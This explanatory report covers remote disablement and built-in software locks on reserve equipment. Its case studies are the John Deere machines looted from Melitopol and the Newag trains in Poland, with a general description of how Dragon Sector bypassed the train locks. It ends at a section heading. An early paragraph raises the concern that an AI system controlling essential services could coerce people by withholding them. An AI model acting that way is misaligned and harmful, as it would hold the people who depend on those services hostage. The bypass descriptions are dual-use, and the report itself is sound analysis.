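# Remote disablement and software locks: how stored or deployed equipment can become unusable

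## Why having a machine is not the same as being able to use it

Remote disablement means making equipment unusable from a distance, through its software. A software lock is code, or a missing permission, that prevents hardware in good condition from working. Both matter a good deal for equipment that people keep for emergencies, because the holder may not discover the problem until an emergency comes.

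A physical reserve is equipment that someone holds, in storage or in use, to manage without new supplies or outside help. A hospital keeps a diesel generator in case the grid fails. A railway owns a few more trains than its timetable needs, so that a spare can run while another is in the workshop. Governments keep reserves on a larger scale. The European Commission's *EU stockpiling strategy* (2025) begins by observing that for decades the EU had enough essential goods but, after COVID-19 and other recent crises, can no longer count on this. A summary of the strategy by the news site EUbusiness lists generators among the goods in rescEU, the EU's shared emergency reserve, and major blackouts among the crises that the stocks are for.

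Stockpiling assumes that what is in the warehouse will work when somebody needs it. Planners know that stocks run down, and the European Commission has called for timely replenishment of rescEU to restore its readiness. A holder can refill a store, charge a battery or drain stale fuel without asking anyone. Software problems are harder to fix: a generator or a train can pass every mechanical inspection and still fail to start, and the holder's own mechanics may have no tool to get it running.

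Remote disablement also concerns researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. A company, state or AI system that ran essential services could coerce people by threatening to withhold those services. Reserve equipment is the obvious defence, but it is a weaker one if the same party also controls the equipment's software.

### What a modern machine needs in order to run

Farm machinery illustrates the layers well because a lawsuit documented them. In an *Amended Complaint* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states accused Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, of monopolising repairs. The parties have since settled, so the accusations remain allegations, but the complaint also plainly describes how the machines work.

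The lowest layer is firmware, software stored inside a machine to operate its parts. It runs on control computers, and a large Deere tractor or combine harvester can have more than 20 of them, each controlling functions that older models performed mechanically. Deere began fitting these computers in the late 1980s, so old machines are not necessarily simple. Many machines also have a data link, usually a mobile modem, which reports their position and condition and can carry instructions back to the machine.

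The data link connects the machine to the maker's servers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which mostly applies from 11 December 2027, calls what these servers do "remote data processing", meaning processing at a distance without which a product could not perform one of its functions. The act counts this processing as part of the product, but the holder cannot store it in a warehouse with the machine.

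Repairs can also depend on service tools. Deere dealers use a program called Service ADVISOR to read and clear fault codes, calibrate control computers, and download code files from a Deere server and install them. A mechanic without the full version cannot reprogram a control computer.

How soon a holder feels the loss of a layer depends on how often the machine needs it. Firmware has to work at every start, whereas a service tool matters only when something breaks, so a tractor may plough for years after its maker's server has become unreachable. A tethered product, by contrast, can become unusable on the day the server goes offline. In an account from Case Western Reserve University, the law professor Aaron Perzanowski describes tethering as a business strategy that makes an item dependent on its seller for ordinary use.

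### Four ways to deny use

The holder is whoever physically has the equipment, lawfully or not. The controlling party is whoever can change, authorise or refuse the software and online services that the equipment needs. This is often the maker, whose legal basis is a licence. Tusikov (2019), in *Regulation through “bricking”*, found that makers of connected household goods sell the object, license the software inside it, and reserve the right to cut off either one. The controlling party can also be a lender, a network operator, an employer's IT department, or the rightful owner of a stolen machine, as with the John Deere machines that looters took from Melitopol in Ukraine.

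| How the controlling party denies use | Does the machine need a connection? | Must anyone act at the time? | Can the holder see it coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote command lock | Yes, to receive the command | Yes: a person or a program sends it | Rarely, though a contract may name the grounds |
| Built-in lock | No | No | Only if the holder knows the condition |
| Failed authorisation check | Usually, unless the machine checks a stored permission | No: a permission can lapse, or a server can fail | Sometimes, from an expiry date or a notice |
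| Refusal of maintenance, parts or updates | Not to run, but often to complete a repair | No: withholding is enough | The refusal, yes; the breakdown that makes it matter, often no |

A **remote command lock** is set by an instruction sent to the machine over a network. Bobcat, which makes small loaders and excavators, sells one as an anti-theft feature. The owner sends the command from an app, according to the Construction Equipment Guide's *Bobcat Machine IQ Remote Engine Disable/Enable Available Across Additional Equipment* (2024). The command prevents an engine that is off from starting and reduces the power of one that is running. The feature needs a subscription and communications hardware on the machine. Hire companies can use it on customers who break the rental terms.

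Car lenders have done something similar for longer. Crootof (2019), in *The Internet of Torts*, describes starter-interrupt devices that let a lender disable a car within days of a missed payment. She cites reports of parents who could not drive a child to the emergency room, and of lenders shutting off cars that were idling at an intersection. Crootof treats the practice as lawful in the United States, but according to the introduction to an article on automated repossession in the ALI Adviser, a law blog, commercial law has no clear answer on whether a creditor may disable goods remotely.

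A remote command can't disable a machine that doesn't receive it, such as one with no signal or with its modem removed. Keeping a machine switched off in storage protects it only partly, because a system that queues commands could deliver one when somebody switches the machine on. A single command can also go to a whole stock of machines at once. Microsoft has been previewing a remote lock for Windows computers that only an administrator can lift. In Cybernews' *Microsoft’s remote lock feature isn’t the kill switch you hoped for*, a security researcher points out that an intruder with an administrator's account could lock 300 laptops simultaneously.

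A **built-in lock** is code already in the machine that stops it when some condition holds, such as a date, a place or a number of days without movement. Removing the modem does not prevent this, and whoever set the condition may have left the company or forgotten about it. A familiar example is the emissions-related shutdown on farm machines, known as "limp mode". Under its settlement with the FTC, Deere must give farmers and independent mechanics the means to restart a machine after such a shutdown. Farmers can read about limp mode beforehand, but a condition that the maker keeps secret gives no warning. This is why the Newag trains in Poland, which would not start after servicing, caused such a dispute. A lock that counts idle days would be about the worst kind for a reserve, because spare machines normally stand idle.

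A machine can become unusable when it fails an **authorisation check**, in which the machine or the network it uses tests whether it has permission to work. The check can fail because the controlling party withdraws the permission, the permission expires, or the server that confirms it goes down. Crootof cites a 2019 outage of Tesla's phone app that lasted for hours and left some drivers stranded.

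Designers decide whether equipment stops or keeps working when a required signal or permission is missing. Equipment that stops fails closed, and equipment that keeps working fails open. Failing closed is useful on an old railway signal, where a broken cable lets the arm return to "danger" and the trains stop. Security engineers also tend to prefer refusing access by default, because people soon notice a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken admission can go unnoticed for years. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a closely related term, *fail secure*, for a system that shuts down to stay secure, even if the failure still does damage. For a standby generator, keeping it running matters more, because its purpose is to supply power during a blackout, and a missing signal should not prevent that.

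Failing open is feasible. Cloudflare's technical documentation page *External Emergency Disconnect* describes software on company computers that regularly fetches an on/off instruction from a server the customer runs. The software changes its behavior only when it receives a valid instruction, so it carries on as before if the server is unreachable or the reply is malformed.

**Refusing maintenance, parts or updates** is the slowest way to make a machine unusable, and it requires no lock at the start. The machine runs until it needs whatever the controlling party is withholding. Software has made that need more frequent. A repair that once took a spanner and a new valve may now end with parts pairing, in which the machine's software accepts a replacement part only after the manufacturer or its tool has approved it. A holder with plenty of genuine spares can therefore still be unable to complete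 a repair.

Holders also have trouble telling in advance which faults they will need a dealer to fix. The plaintiffs in the Deere case examined fault codes across 14 families of equipment and identified 2,958 that only a dealer could resolve. Of these, 185 (about 6%) came with a message telling the owner to contact a dealer. A Deere witness said the company kept no reference list of the codes an owner could clear without a dealer.

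The settlement requires Deere to open its dealer-level repair resources, including pairing, for ten years. Deere estimates that a combine lasts an average of 17 years, so many machines will outlast the order unless a court extends it. Legislation also has gaps. The Oregon Legislature's *An Act Relating to a right to repair consumer electronic equipment* (2024) bars manufacturers from using parts pairing to block a working replacement part in products new to the market after 1 January 2025. It exempts farm tractors, portable generators and medical devices, which are much of what an emergency reserve would contain.

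A bypass is a way to make locked equipment work without the controlling party's consent. Restoration is the return of locked or failed equipment to use by any route, including a bypass, a court order, a new control computer, or a change of mind by the controlling party. Microsoft's remote lock, for example, stays on after the laptop restarts, but Microsoft leaves the recovery tools and start-up from a USB stick available, so a person with physical access to the laptop has a way to bypass it.

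### Choice, accident and neglect

Tusikov uses "bricking" only for impairment that a company intends, and Crootof separates deliberate company acts from malfunctions and criminal hacks. This report also distinguishes denial by intent. Denial is chosen when somebody decides that equipment should stop working, or withdraws a service knowing that the equipment will stop as a result. It is accidental when nobody decided anything, and it is neglect when somebody let a dependency lapse but could have maintained it.

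A company may deliberately disable equipment without any hostility toward its owners. In 2016 Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phones were catching fire, and a recall brought back more than 90% of them. Samsung then sent the remaining US phones an update that stopped them from charging. In the same year Nest, a sister company of Google, closed the service behind Revolv, a hub through which households ran their lights, motion sensors and garage doors. The hubs stopped working for every customer, and Nest offered refunds. Tusikov quotes a comment from one man who complained that his security lights would no longer react to motion.

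The difference between an accidental outage and a deliberate lock matters for restoration. After an accident, the controlling party usually wants the equipment back in service and will help, while after a deliberate lock it can restore the equipment but has a reason not to. The difference also limits what a case can prove. Tesla's outage is good evidence that some drivers depended on a server, and so that whoever controlled the server could have stranded them on purpose, but not that anyone would.

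Neglect probably threatens a reserve more often than malice does, though nobody seems to have counted. *If the steel survives the code* (2026), from the Dutch innovation site IO+, argues that a machine left in a shed for thirty years will usually run again with a little care, while a program left alone for five often will not start, because the outside services it relied on have gone. No figures support this rule of thumb, but the examples are solid enough. Phone companies are closing their 2G networks to free radio spectrum, so Dutch grid operators are having to remove hundreds of thousands of electricity meters that still measure accurately but whose modems will soon have no signal. Alarm buttons for frail elderly people face the same problem, though the phone companies did not set out to disable them.

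Some episodes involve both neglect and choice. IO+ also reports that a supermarket lost €100,000 worth of food when intruders reached its refrigeration controllers over the internet and set them to 50 degrees. The compressors were in excellent order, but the controllers still had factory passwords and had gone years without a security patch. A modern control panel would have fitted the old refrigeration system without any changes to the freezers, but the franchisees had thought it too expensive.

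## The John Deere machines looted from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops emptied a farm machinery dealership in occupied Ukraine, and somebody then remotely locked at least some of the machines. The episode became the standard example of a remote command lock on heavy equipment. People tell it both as a story of looters getting what they deserved and as a warning to every farmer whose tractor has a modem. Both versions come from one short news report, which relied mostly on one person.

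### From the dealer's yard to Chechnya

Russian forces had held Melitopol, a farming city in south-eastern Ukraine, since early March 2022. Agrotek, a John Deere dealer with eight stores according to the US trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022), had a branch there. Farm machinery was hard to find that year, and DTN's *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) notes that the Russians had found a dealer with some in stock.

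CNN published the story on 1 May, and CTV News carried it in full. Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* relied on a contact in Melitopol whose name they withheld for safety. According to the contact, the troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Over the next few weeks they took everything else, 27 pieces of machinery worth nearly $5 million. The combines cost $300,000 each. Rival groups of soldiers took part, some coming in the morning and some in the evening. One of the flatbed trucks had a white "Z" painted on it, the mark of the invasion force.

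Some of the machinery was taken to a nearby village. The rest travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, and its GPS equipment showed the route, with the last position in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The contact said that the looters discovered there that they could not even turn the harvesters on. When CNN published its report, the machines were apparently at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital, and the looters seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection. If that failed, the looters could still sell the harvesters for parts.

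### How good the evidence is

The theft is well supported. *Russia is massively robbing farmers in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* (2022), published by Ukraine's ombudsman on 28 April, three days before CNN's report, described a convoy with disguised number plates taking farm machinery and grain from Melitopol to Crimea. The dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had been posting about the thefts on Facebook for two months, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). The National Resistance Center, a Ukrainian defence ministry site, accuses the private forces of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov of stealing farm machinery across the neighbouring Kherson region. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the accounts are consistent, and the involvement of Kadyrov's forces would explain why the machines went to Chechnya, an otherwise odd destination.

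A video that circulated with the story adds no evidence about the Melitopol theft. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) includes the footage, which shows tractors and combines on lorries under police escort. However, the Ukrainian caption places the theft in Donetsk region, and some of the combines are Claas machines.

The evidence for the lock is weaker. The contact was in Melitopol, hundreds of miles from the farm where the harvesters would not start. Tracking data could have shown where the machines were, and perhaps that their engines were off, but not what the looters had realised or whom they had hired, so that part was presumably hearsay. The only other source is Väderstad, a Swedish company, some of whose seeding equipment was among the stolen goods. DW reports that Väderstad commented under Agrotek's posts that the machines had been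 remotely locked. A public statement from a named company carries some weight, but DW's paraphrase doesn't make clear which machines Väderstad meant. A seeder is towed behind a tractor and has no engine, so at most somebody could have disabled the electronics that control its sowing.

The CNN report also does not establish that all 27 machines stopped working. According to its opening sentence, the dealer's whole stock went to Chechnya, and Telishevska repeated this in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* for the Ukrainian site Babel. Later in the report, CNN's contact says that some of the machines went to Chechnya and others to the nearby village, and mentions only harvesters failing to start. The number of machines shown to have been stopped by a remote lock could be as low as two.

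It is also unclear who locked the machines. The Drive (2022) noted at the time that the reports did not say. Farm Equipment credited the dealership, Telishevska credited "the owners", and Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* and the Prindle Institute's *Kill-Switch Tractors and Techno-Pessimism* credited the manufacturer. All of them were retelling CNN's report, so counting them does not settle the question. The writer Cory Doctorow named the dealership in May, but in August he wrote on his blog, Pluralistic, that Deere had "trumpeted" the locking.

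Deere seems to have said nothing about it in public. The Drive and DTN both questioned manufacturers but had received no answer when they published. John Deere's statement on the war covers its suspended shipments to Russia and its decision not to renew Russian dealers' contracts in November 2022, but not Melitopol. No later report seems to have traced the machines, so it is not publicly known whether the consultants succeeded. They had some chance, because dealers in Russia were still under contract that May and people with genuine Deere service tools were probably in the country. Unofficial tools also existed, and DW notes that some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around repair restrictions.

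### How somebody could lock a harvester from a distance

Deere's own material documents most of the path a lock would have to take. The path begins with the machine's data link, also called a telematics unit. Farmer's Weekly's *John Deere’s digital security* lists Deere's system, JDLink, as standard on the company's large tractors in the UK and Ireland, with functions that include remote access. A John Deere brochure (2023) describes how the unit then sends its data over the mobile phone network to Deere's cloud server, where registered users can view it. Owners can draw a geofence, a virtual boundary, and find out when a machine crosses it. A John Deere flyer describes these location services under the heading of machine security. They help an owner find a stolen machine but don't stop it.

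Information also travels from the server to the machine. With Service ADVISOR Remote, the online version of the dealers' repair program, a John Deere dealer can clear fault codes and push software updates to a machine without visiting it. John Deere's *Connected Support technology* also lists remote reprogramming, "with your permission". These commands can reach the engine controller, the computer that manages the fuel supply. If new software or a changed setting makes the controller withhold fuel, the engine will not run, even if it is in perfect condition.

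The use of this path on Agrotek's harvesters remains an inference. None of these Deere pages describes a command for immobilising stolen machines. The dealer may have sent an altered setting through the repair system, or Deere may have had a function that it did not advertise. Neither would have required unusual technology. Bobcat openly sells an anti-theft command that works in much the same way, which Lawn & Landscape describes as the first feature to let owners send instructions through a system that had previously only reported data.

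*Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns*, an article in the security magazine CSO (2022), attributes the lock to "VIN-locking", in which only authorised technicians can enter the codes needed to work on a machine's internal network. This is closely related to parts pairing. VIN-locking may explain why the looters could not simply undo the lock, but it does not explain how an instruction reached a harvester in Chechnya.

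The mobile link could plausibly have reached the machines in Zakhan Yurt, since Deere's telematics contract for the region (John Deere, 2018) includes both Ukraine and Russia in its territory. If the tracking to Zakhan Yurt came through JDLink, the machines were still in contact when they arrived. Dealers sell the service, but the contract is between the customer and Deere. A dealer's instruction would normally pass through Deere's server, so the claims that the dealer disabled the machines and that Deere did may both be partly true.

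A missing key could also stop a machine from starting. Farmer's Weekly describes an immobiliser on Deere tractors in the UK and Ireland that prevents them from starting without their own key, even if another Deere key turns in the ignition. If Agrotek's machines had something similar, looters with the wrong keys would have been unable to start them, just as with a remote lock. But troops normally load combines by driving them onto trailers, which would mean that the engines had started in Melitopol. A remote lock is therefore still the likelier explanation.

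### Doctorow's objection

Doctorow's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors* (Pluralistic, 2022) was among the first pieces to argue that the story should worry people. He reasons that if Deere's authorised technicians can disable any tractor anywhere, so can anyone who "suborns, hacks or blackmails" one of them. He suggests that Russia's military hackers, who had already practised on Ukrainian infrastructure, might try. They could then use the method that disabled the looted machines to shut down working farms across Ukraine.

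He expanded the argument in Pluralistic's *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"*, where he concedes that software locks make stolen goods somewhat less valuable and malicious code harder to install. He thinks these benefits are small compared with the dangers that an outsider could disable every machine at once and that owners could not repair bad code themselves. He also claims that Deere built the locks to control American farmers and that catching thieves was incidental. As a precedent, he points to the starter-interrupt devices that car lenders use, citing a 2010 case in which a hacker got into such a system and disabled cars that a dealer had sold.

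The damage an attacker could do by blackmailing a technician depends on how many machines that technician can access. Doctorow assumes that the access covers any machine in the world. On its pages, Deere describes "your dealer" acting with the owner's permission, which suggests that accounts are tied to particular customers, though Deere does not say there what enforces the limit. If an account covers only one dealer's customers, the attacker would reach only some of the farms in a district, and would need to get into Deere's central systems to stop a country's tractors.

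John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, told CSO he thought hackers could do serious damage only by breaking into one of the big manufacturers. Even then, he said, they would have to attack farm by farm, which is an inefficient way to bring down a country's agriculture. He was glad that owners could find and disable stolen machines.

The first half of Fulton's reply partly supports Doctorow, because a few large manufacturers are the kind of target Doctorow fears. iFixit, a repair company that campaigns against such locks, put Deere's share of the US market in 2021 at 53% of large tractors and 60% of combines. The second half of the reply holds only if an intruder cannot send one instruction to many machines. Manufacturers routinely distribute software in bulk, so an intruder may not need to work farm by farm.

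Still, a national shutdown would be difficult. DTN reports that before the war Ukraine had about 130,000 tractors and 28,000 combines from many makers. Deere reportedly had 35% of the tractor market in 2014, with the rest split among Belarusian, Western and local brands. An attack through Deere's servers would not reach other makers' machines or any Deere machine without a working modem.

### What security researchers got into

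Public research has found weaknesses in Deere's security but has not demonstrated a mass shutdown. In August 2021 an Australian researcher known as Sick Codes presented flaws in the company's online services at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. He said his group could do whatever it wanted in the Operations Center, the website through which farmers manage their machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. *Farm equipment security at DEF CON 29* (Root, 2021), written for the security company Kaspersky, describes what he actually demonstrated. The site let anyone test usernames without limit, and about 1,000 guesses based on the names of large companies produced 192 hits. Another service revealed the owner and location of any machine in its database, and a password left in the code led to access keys for what appeared to be further internal systems.

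Root points out that Sick Codes never showed a direct way to use these flaws to reach a moving machine. Because the mistakes were so elementary, Sick Codes inferred that the controls on the machines themselves would be just as weak. That suspicion is reasonable but "remains an assumption". Deere was slow to respond, and Sick Codes brought in CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, before the company fixed the flaws.

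A year later he hacked Deere's hardware. He bought a Deere display unit on eBay for about $7,000, attached components to its circuit board until he had full control, and then ran a farm-themed version of the video game *Doom* on it. The hack bypassed the check that reserves some functions for dealers, and Farm Equipment (2022) reports that it let him take control of several tractor models through their displays. But it required physical access to the unit. In The Record's *Q & A* he says the hack was "not remote", and Deere replied that anyone with unlimited physical access and time can eventually interfere with a device.

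This result is weak evidence for Doctorow's argument, since an attacker who has to open every tractor cannot stop thousands of them. It is more relevant to the looters' chances, because they had the machines and plenty of time. Sick Codes told The Record that the work had originally taken him a long time but that he could now do it in about an hour. His method worked on a display rather than an engine controller, so he did not show that it would have defeated the Melitopol lock.

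Deere has put more effort into security since then. By November 2025 it had paid outside researchers over $1.5 million for reporting flaws, and 84 researchers were taking part, according to John Deere's *Hacker Heroes* (2025). It also held a contest in 2022 in which 20 students tried to hack a tractor. The 2025 event, at Iowa State University, drew two dozen students, according to WGLT's *College students hacked into tractors. Manufacturers wanted them to do it* (2025). Farmers have also won better access to repair tools through litigation, as Liu and Trendacosta report in *Farmers Are Getting Control Of Their Equipment Back* (2026). The machines can still be accessed remotely, which is now harder for outsiders but unchanged for Deere and its dealers.

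The clearest evidence that an attacker could reach many tractors at once comes from a steering kit made by a different company, FJ Dynamics. Felix Eberstaller and Bernhard Rader presented flaws in the kit at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. According to the page *Talks & Presentations*, the flaws affected more than 46,000 tractors worldwide, and the consequences included remote tracking and control. This undercuts Fulton's farm-by-farm point, although a steering kit is not an engine lock and the researchers were demonstrating a weakness rather than reporting an attack.

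The current view in the trade is somewhere between Doctorow's and Fulton's. *After the freezer hacks* (Morrison, 2026), which followed the attacks on European supermarket freezers, reports that a single incident is unlikely to cause general food shortages, but that an attack on shared technology, or at a critical time of year, could seriously disrupt supply. A farmer whose combine will not start for two weeks at harvest can lose the crop, while the same fault in January is a nuisance.

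### Thieves and lawful owners

If the contact was right, the lock kept the looters from using the harvesters for at least some weeks. But it helped Agrotek less than the headlines implied, because the dealer did not get the machines back and still lost almost $5 million worth of stock. The looters also kept the spare parts and any equipment that had no engine to lock.

The same command would also disable a lawful owner's machine, because an engine controller that accepts a properly authorised command carries it out regardless of who is in the cab. Deere's promise to act only with permission is a rule for its staff and dealers, not a physical limit on the machine. Unlike a thief, the owner has a contract, access to a court, and a manufacturer that wants to keep selling tractors, but these remedies take time. A thief in Chechnya could wait months for a consultant to find a bypass, whereas a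 farmer with ripe wheat, or a government that has just opened its emergency store, needs the machine that week.

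## The Newag trains that would not start after servicing

Passenger trains in Poland stopped because of code already on board, according to the researchers who examined them, whereas the Melitopol lock reportedly took effect when somebody sent an instruction. The people shut out of the trains were the lawful owners and the workshop they had hired. Newag, the manufacturer, based in Nowy Sącz in southern Poland, denies that it built in any lock, and no court has settled the matter. The evidence is still much fuller than for the looted harvesters, because the researchers examined the trains' computers directly and described publicly what they found.

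### The tender and the first stuck trains

Redford, q3k and MrTick described the case in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, a talk at a hackers' congress in December 2023. In 2016, Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia, bought eleven Impuls 45WE trains. These are electric multiple units, passenger trains that need no separate locomotive. Each one requires a major overhaul after a million kilometres. Newag's warranty had expired by the time the first trains reached that distance, so the railway could choose who did the work.

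The operator invited bids on 4 June 2021, according to Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), a white book in which the company defends itself and gives its own chronology. The bidders were Newag, a workshop in Mińsk Mazowiecki, and Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent maintenance company. SPS offered to overhaul all eleven trains for about $5.5 million, and Newag wanted about $750,000 more, according to *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), an account by the Polish security site BadCyber. SPS won, and in September it signed a contract that allowed 60 working days for each train. Newag complains that price was the only criterion.

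The first train reached SPS in early 2022. Mechanics took it apart, sent the components to their makers for checking, and put it back together following about 20,000 pages of Newag's instructions. The cab display then showed that the train was ready, but when somebody pushed the driver's lever forward, the brakes released and the train did not move. The inverters, which feed current to the motors, were supplying no voltage, and nothing in the manuals explained why.

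A second train went through the same overhaul with the same result. SPS then tried to tow one of the stationary trains with a working Impuls, but the working train also stopped once mechanics had coupled them. The researchers had not explained this when BadCyber wrote. At a workshop in Szczecin, in the north-west, another Impuls failed similarly after servicing. Koleje Dolnośląskie soon lost the use of its six longest trains, so it cut its timetable and passengers squeezed into shorter trains. SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 for each day a train sat in its workshop. Monitor's *Hekerji odkrili zakaj se poljski vlaki kvarijo*, a Slovenian report, puts the total at 2 million zlotys (€462,000).

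BadCyber writes that Newag refused to help, but by Newag's own chronology it was willing on certain conditions. It asked SPS for records in May 2022 and wanted the train brought to Nowy Sącz before it would quote for the job. On 26 May, Newag announced that data from the train's black-box recorder showed that somebody had interfered with the software. SPS denied this the next day and said the train had to stay where it was because SPS had asked for a court expert to inspect it. Newag said publicly that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but BadCyber notes that the 20,000 pages do not mention one.

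### How three hackers got a train moving

When SPS's mechanics and electricians ran out of ideas, somebody there searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team that had done well in hacking contests. Three people took the job. Michał Kowalczyk and Sergiusz Bazański, who go by Redford and q3k, had experience reverse engineering low-level software. Jakub Stępniewicz, or MrTick, knew industrial control systems.

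The team had a stationary train and two spare control computers, but no documentation for the computers. The manufacturer's tools could load a new program but could not copy out the existing one, so the team first had to find another way to read the memory. Then they compared copies from trains that ran with copies from trains that did not. This was slow because nearly every train had a different version of the software. Eventually the team found a few stored values that were set in one train and zero in another. They could test their guesses at a desk, since a control computer on its own would run for a short while and show whether it was ready to power the inverters.

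About six weeks in, Koleje Dolnośląskie lost patience and decided to give the trains to Newag, including some that SPS had not yet started on. SPS expected to lose the contract within a week. By the last night both spare computers had broken down. The researchers got one working again at two in the morning, and one researcher took it to the workshop. The Impuls would not start at first because the team had forgotten one value, but it moved at 8:42. The railway's delegation arrived at 9:30 that morning, in August 2022, and let SPS keep the contract.

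The team later turned its method into a tool that removes the locks from a train's computer, and operators elsewhere in Poland used it on their own trains. The first restoration had taken about two months and nearly came too late, but later ones could use the existing method. For reserve equipment too, the first holder to need a bypass may wait a long time for it, but others with the same equipment can benefit if whoever developed it is free to share it.

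The tool cannot remove every lock. Woźniak explains in *Newag admits* that one part of the computer's memory holds the program and another holds settings that have to survive a loss of power, much as in a home wifi router. Dragon Sector changed only the settings, because a modified program would have needed full recertification before the trains could legally carry passengers. Where a lock depended on the calendar instead of a stored setting, the researchers left the train as it was.

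### The locks in the code

After getting a train to move, the researchers still did not know why it had stopped. They spent months more on the code and reported several conditions that could stop a train, which varied from train to train.

One of the most common locks was an idle timer. According to PC Gamer's *They're putting DRM in trains, now*, which reported on the congress talk, a train locked permanently if it went more than ten days without running at 60 km/h or faster for at least three minutes. The contract allowed SPS 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, per overhaul, so a train that took close to the scheduled time was certain to exceed the limit. Later software raised the limit to 21 days, so a train could stand idle for a short repair but would still lock during an overhaul.

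The researchers also recognised some numbers in the code as map coordinates. The coordinates marked out rectangles around railway workshops, and a train that spent at least ten days inside one of them could no longer run. BadCyber printed the coordinates of seven rectangles. The first is a strip about 550 metres long and 40 metres wide near the main station in Bydgoszcz, on the site of Pesa, another Polish trainmaker. Dziennik Gazeta Prawna's *Newag pozywa Dragon Sector za zhakowanie swych pociągów* reports that SPS's hall was among the locations. Newag's works in Nowy Sącz was also included, but the code disabled trains there only if an additional switch was on, presumably so that somebody could test the lock there.

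Another rectangle, in Mińsk Mazowiecki, where the third bidder in the 2021 tender has its workshop, measures about 770 by 650 metres and is probably large enough to include the main line. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reports that one batch of 45WE trains switched off while passing through the town's station with passengers on board. The software in that batch evidently had no ten-day delay. Newag delivered slightly different programs with each batch, which may also be why accounts of the conditions do not match exactly.

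On some trains, the computer checked the serial number of one part and blocked the train if the number had changed. This is parts pairing, but nobody had told the owner about it. Elsewhere the team found an instruction to "break down" after a million kilometres, when the major overhaul is due.

One condition depended on the date. On 21 November 2022, an Impuls that was not in any workshop reported a failed compressor and would not raise its pantographs, the arms that collect current from the overhead line. Mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. The researchers found code that made the train's computer report a compressor failure whenever the day was 21 or later, the month was 11 or later, and the year was 2021 or later.

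An independent workshop had been due to service this train in November 2021, so whoever wrote the test probably meant "on or after 21 November 2021". But that requires comparing the years first, then the months if the years are equal, and the days only if the months are equal too. The code compared each number separately, with these results:

| Date | Day 21 or later? | Month 11 or later? | Year 2021 or later? | Result |
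|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | False fault, but the train was out of service |
| 1 December 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | No fault |
| 25 January 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | No fault |
| 20 November 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No fault |
| 21 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | False fault in normal service |

The train had gone in for its overhaul early and returned to service in January 2022. The test was false because the month was 1, so the train ran for ten more months. A correctly written test would have been true throughout that time. The train would then have come out of its overhaul unable to run, and the workshop would have looked responsible.

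Because of the mistake, anyone who knew the code could predict that the fault would appear every year from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, and clear by itself on the first of the next month. An ordinary mechanical fault seems unlikely to follow such a timetable. BadCyber published the three conditions on 6 December 2023. On 21 December, a Newag train had a compressor malfunction, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor*. Bazański told the congress that it was the same train.

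Dragon Sector analysed the software of 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them. Many of the 29 came to the team because they had already failed, so this proportion may not hold for Newag trains in general.

A sequence of button presses in the cab and on its display could lift the lock without special equipment. No manual mentioned this either. After the press reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed the sequence, but q3k confirms that the newer versions kept the locks. The hidden sequence suggests that somebody expected to have to unlock trains quickly. It seems to have been removed because somebody did not want SPS to find it.

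None of these conditions depended on a message from outside, so they were built-in locks. The researchers also found a possible remote lock in one train, a box that connected the on-board network to a mobile phone modem. The train's computer sent the box the status of the locks, and everything else kept working when the team removed it. q3k, one of the researchers, wrote that the modem units "in some cases appeared to be able to lock the train remotely". No account describes anybody using them to stop a train, and the stoppages that the team could explain all came from conditions in the code. The Newag case is therefore strong evidence about built-in locks but only weak evidence about remote ones.

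### The trains that were only waiting

The idle timer stopped trains that SPS had never worked on. In the spring of 2022, locked trains were taking up SPS's storage space, so two more that were due for an overhaul had to wait with the railway. When SPS had room for them, they would not start either, according to iFixit's account of an interview with Kowalczyk. Newag's chronology supports this, though the company wrote it for the opposite purpose. It records that on 2 June 2022 Koleje Dolnośląskie reported faults on trains 019 and 029 that had appeared before the railway sent the trains for servicing.

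This was awkward for Newag, which had been blaming SPS's workmanship. Newag repaired both trains without saying what it had fixed. Dragon Sector then examined them and found that the trains' idle limit had risen from 10 days to 21.

Each locked train in SPS's yard also made the next one wait longer, which made it more likely to lock too. The same could happen to any reserve that depends on a busy workshop, because more machines stand still for longer when repairs fall behind in a crisis.

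Spare trains are the most exposed to such a timer because they normally stand idle. Starting them every week and shunting them around the yard would not have prevented a lock, because the timer required three minutes at 60 km/h, which means a run on the open line. A spare could pass a full inspection one day and lock the next, and staff would find out when they needed it to replace a train that had broken down.

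More spares of the same type would not help much, because they would run similar code and stand idle at the same time. Passengers in Lower Silesia could still travel because the railway had other, shorter trains that worked.

The lock that used coordinates was probably less dangerous to trains held in reserve than the crude timer it followed, although it is much harder to excuse. It counted only days spent in a rival's workshop, so it did not affect a train parked in its owner's yard. It was also easy to get around. iFixit reports that Koleje Mazowieckie, the regional railway around Warsaw, disconnected the satellite receiver. Without a position, the computer could not place the train inside any rectangle, so the lock failed open and the train could run. Disconnecting the receiver would not defeat a timer that needs only a clock and a speedometer.

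### Newag's defence

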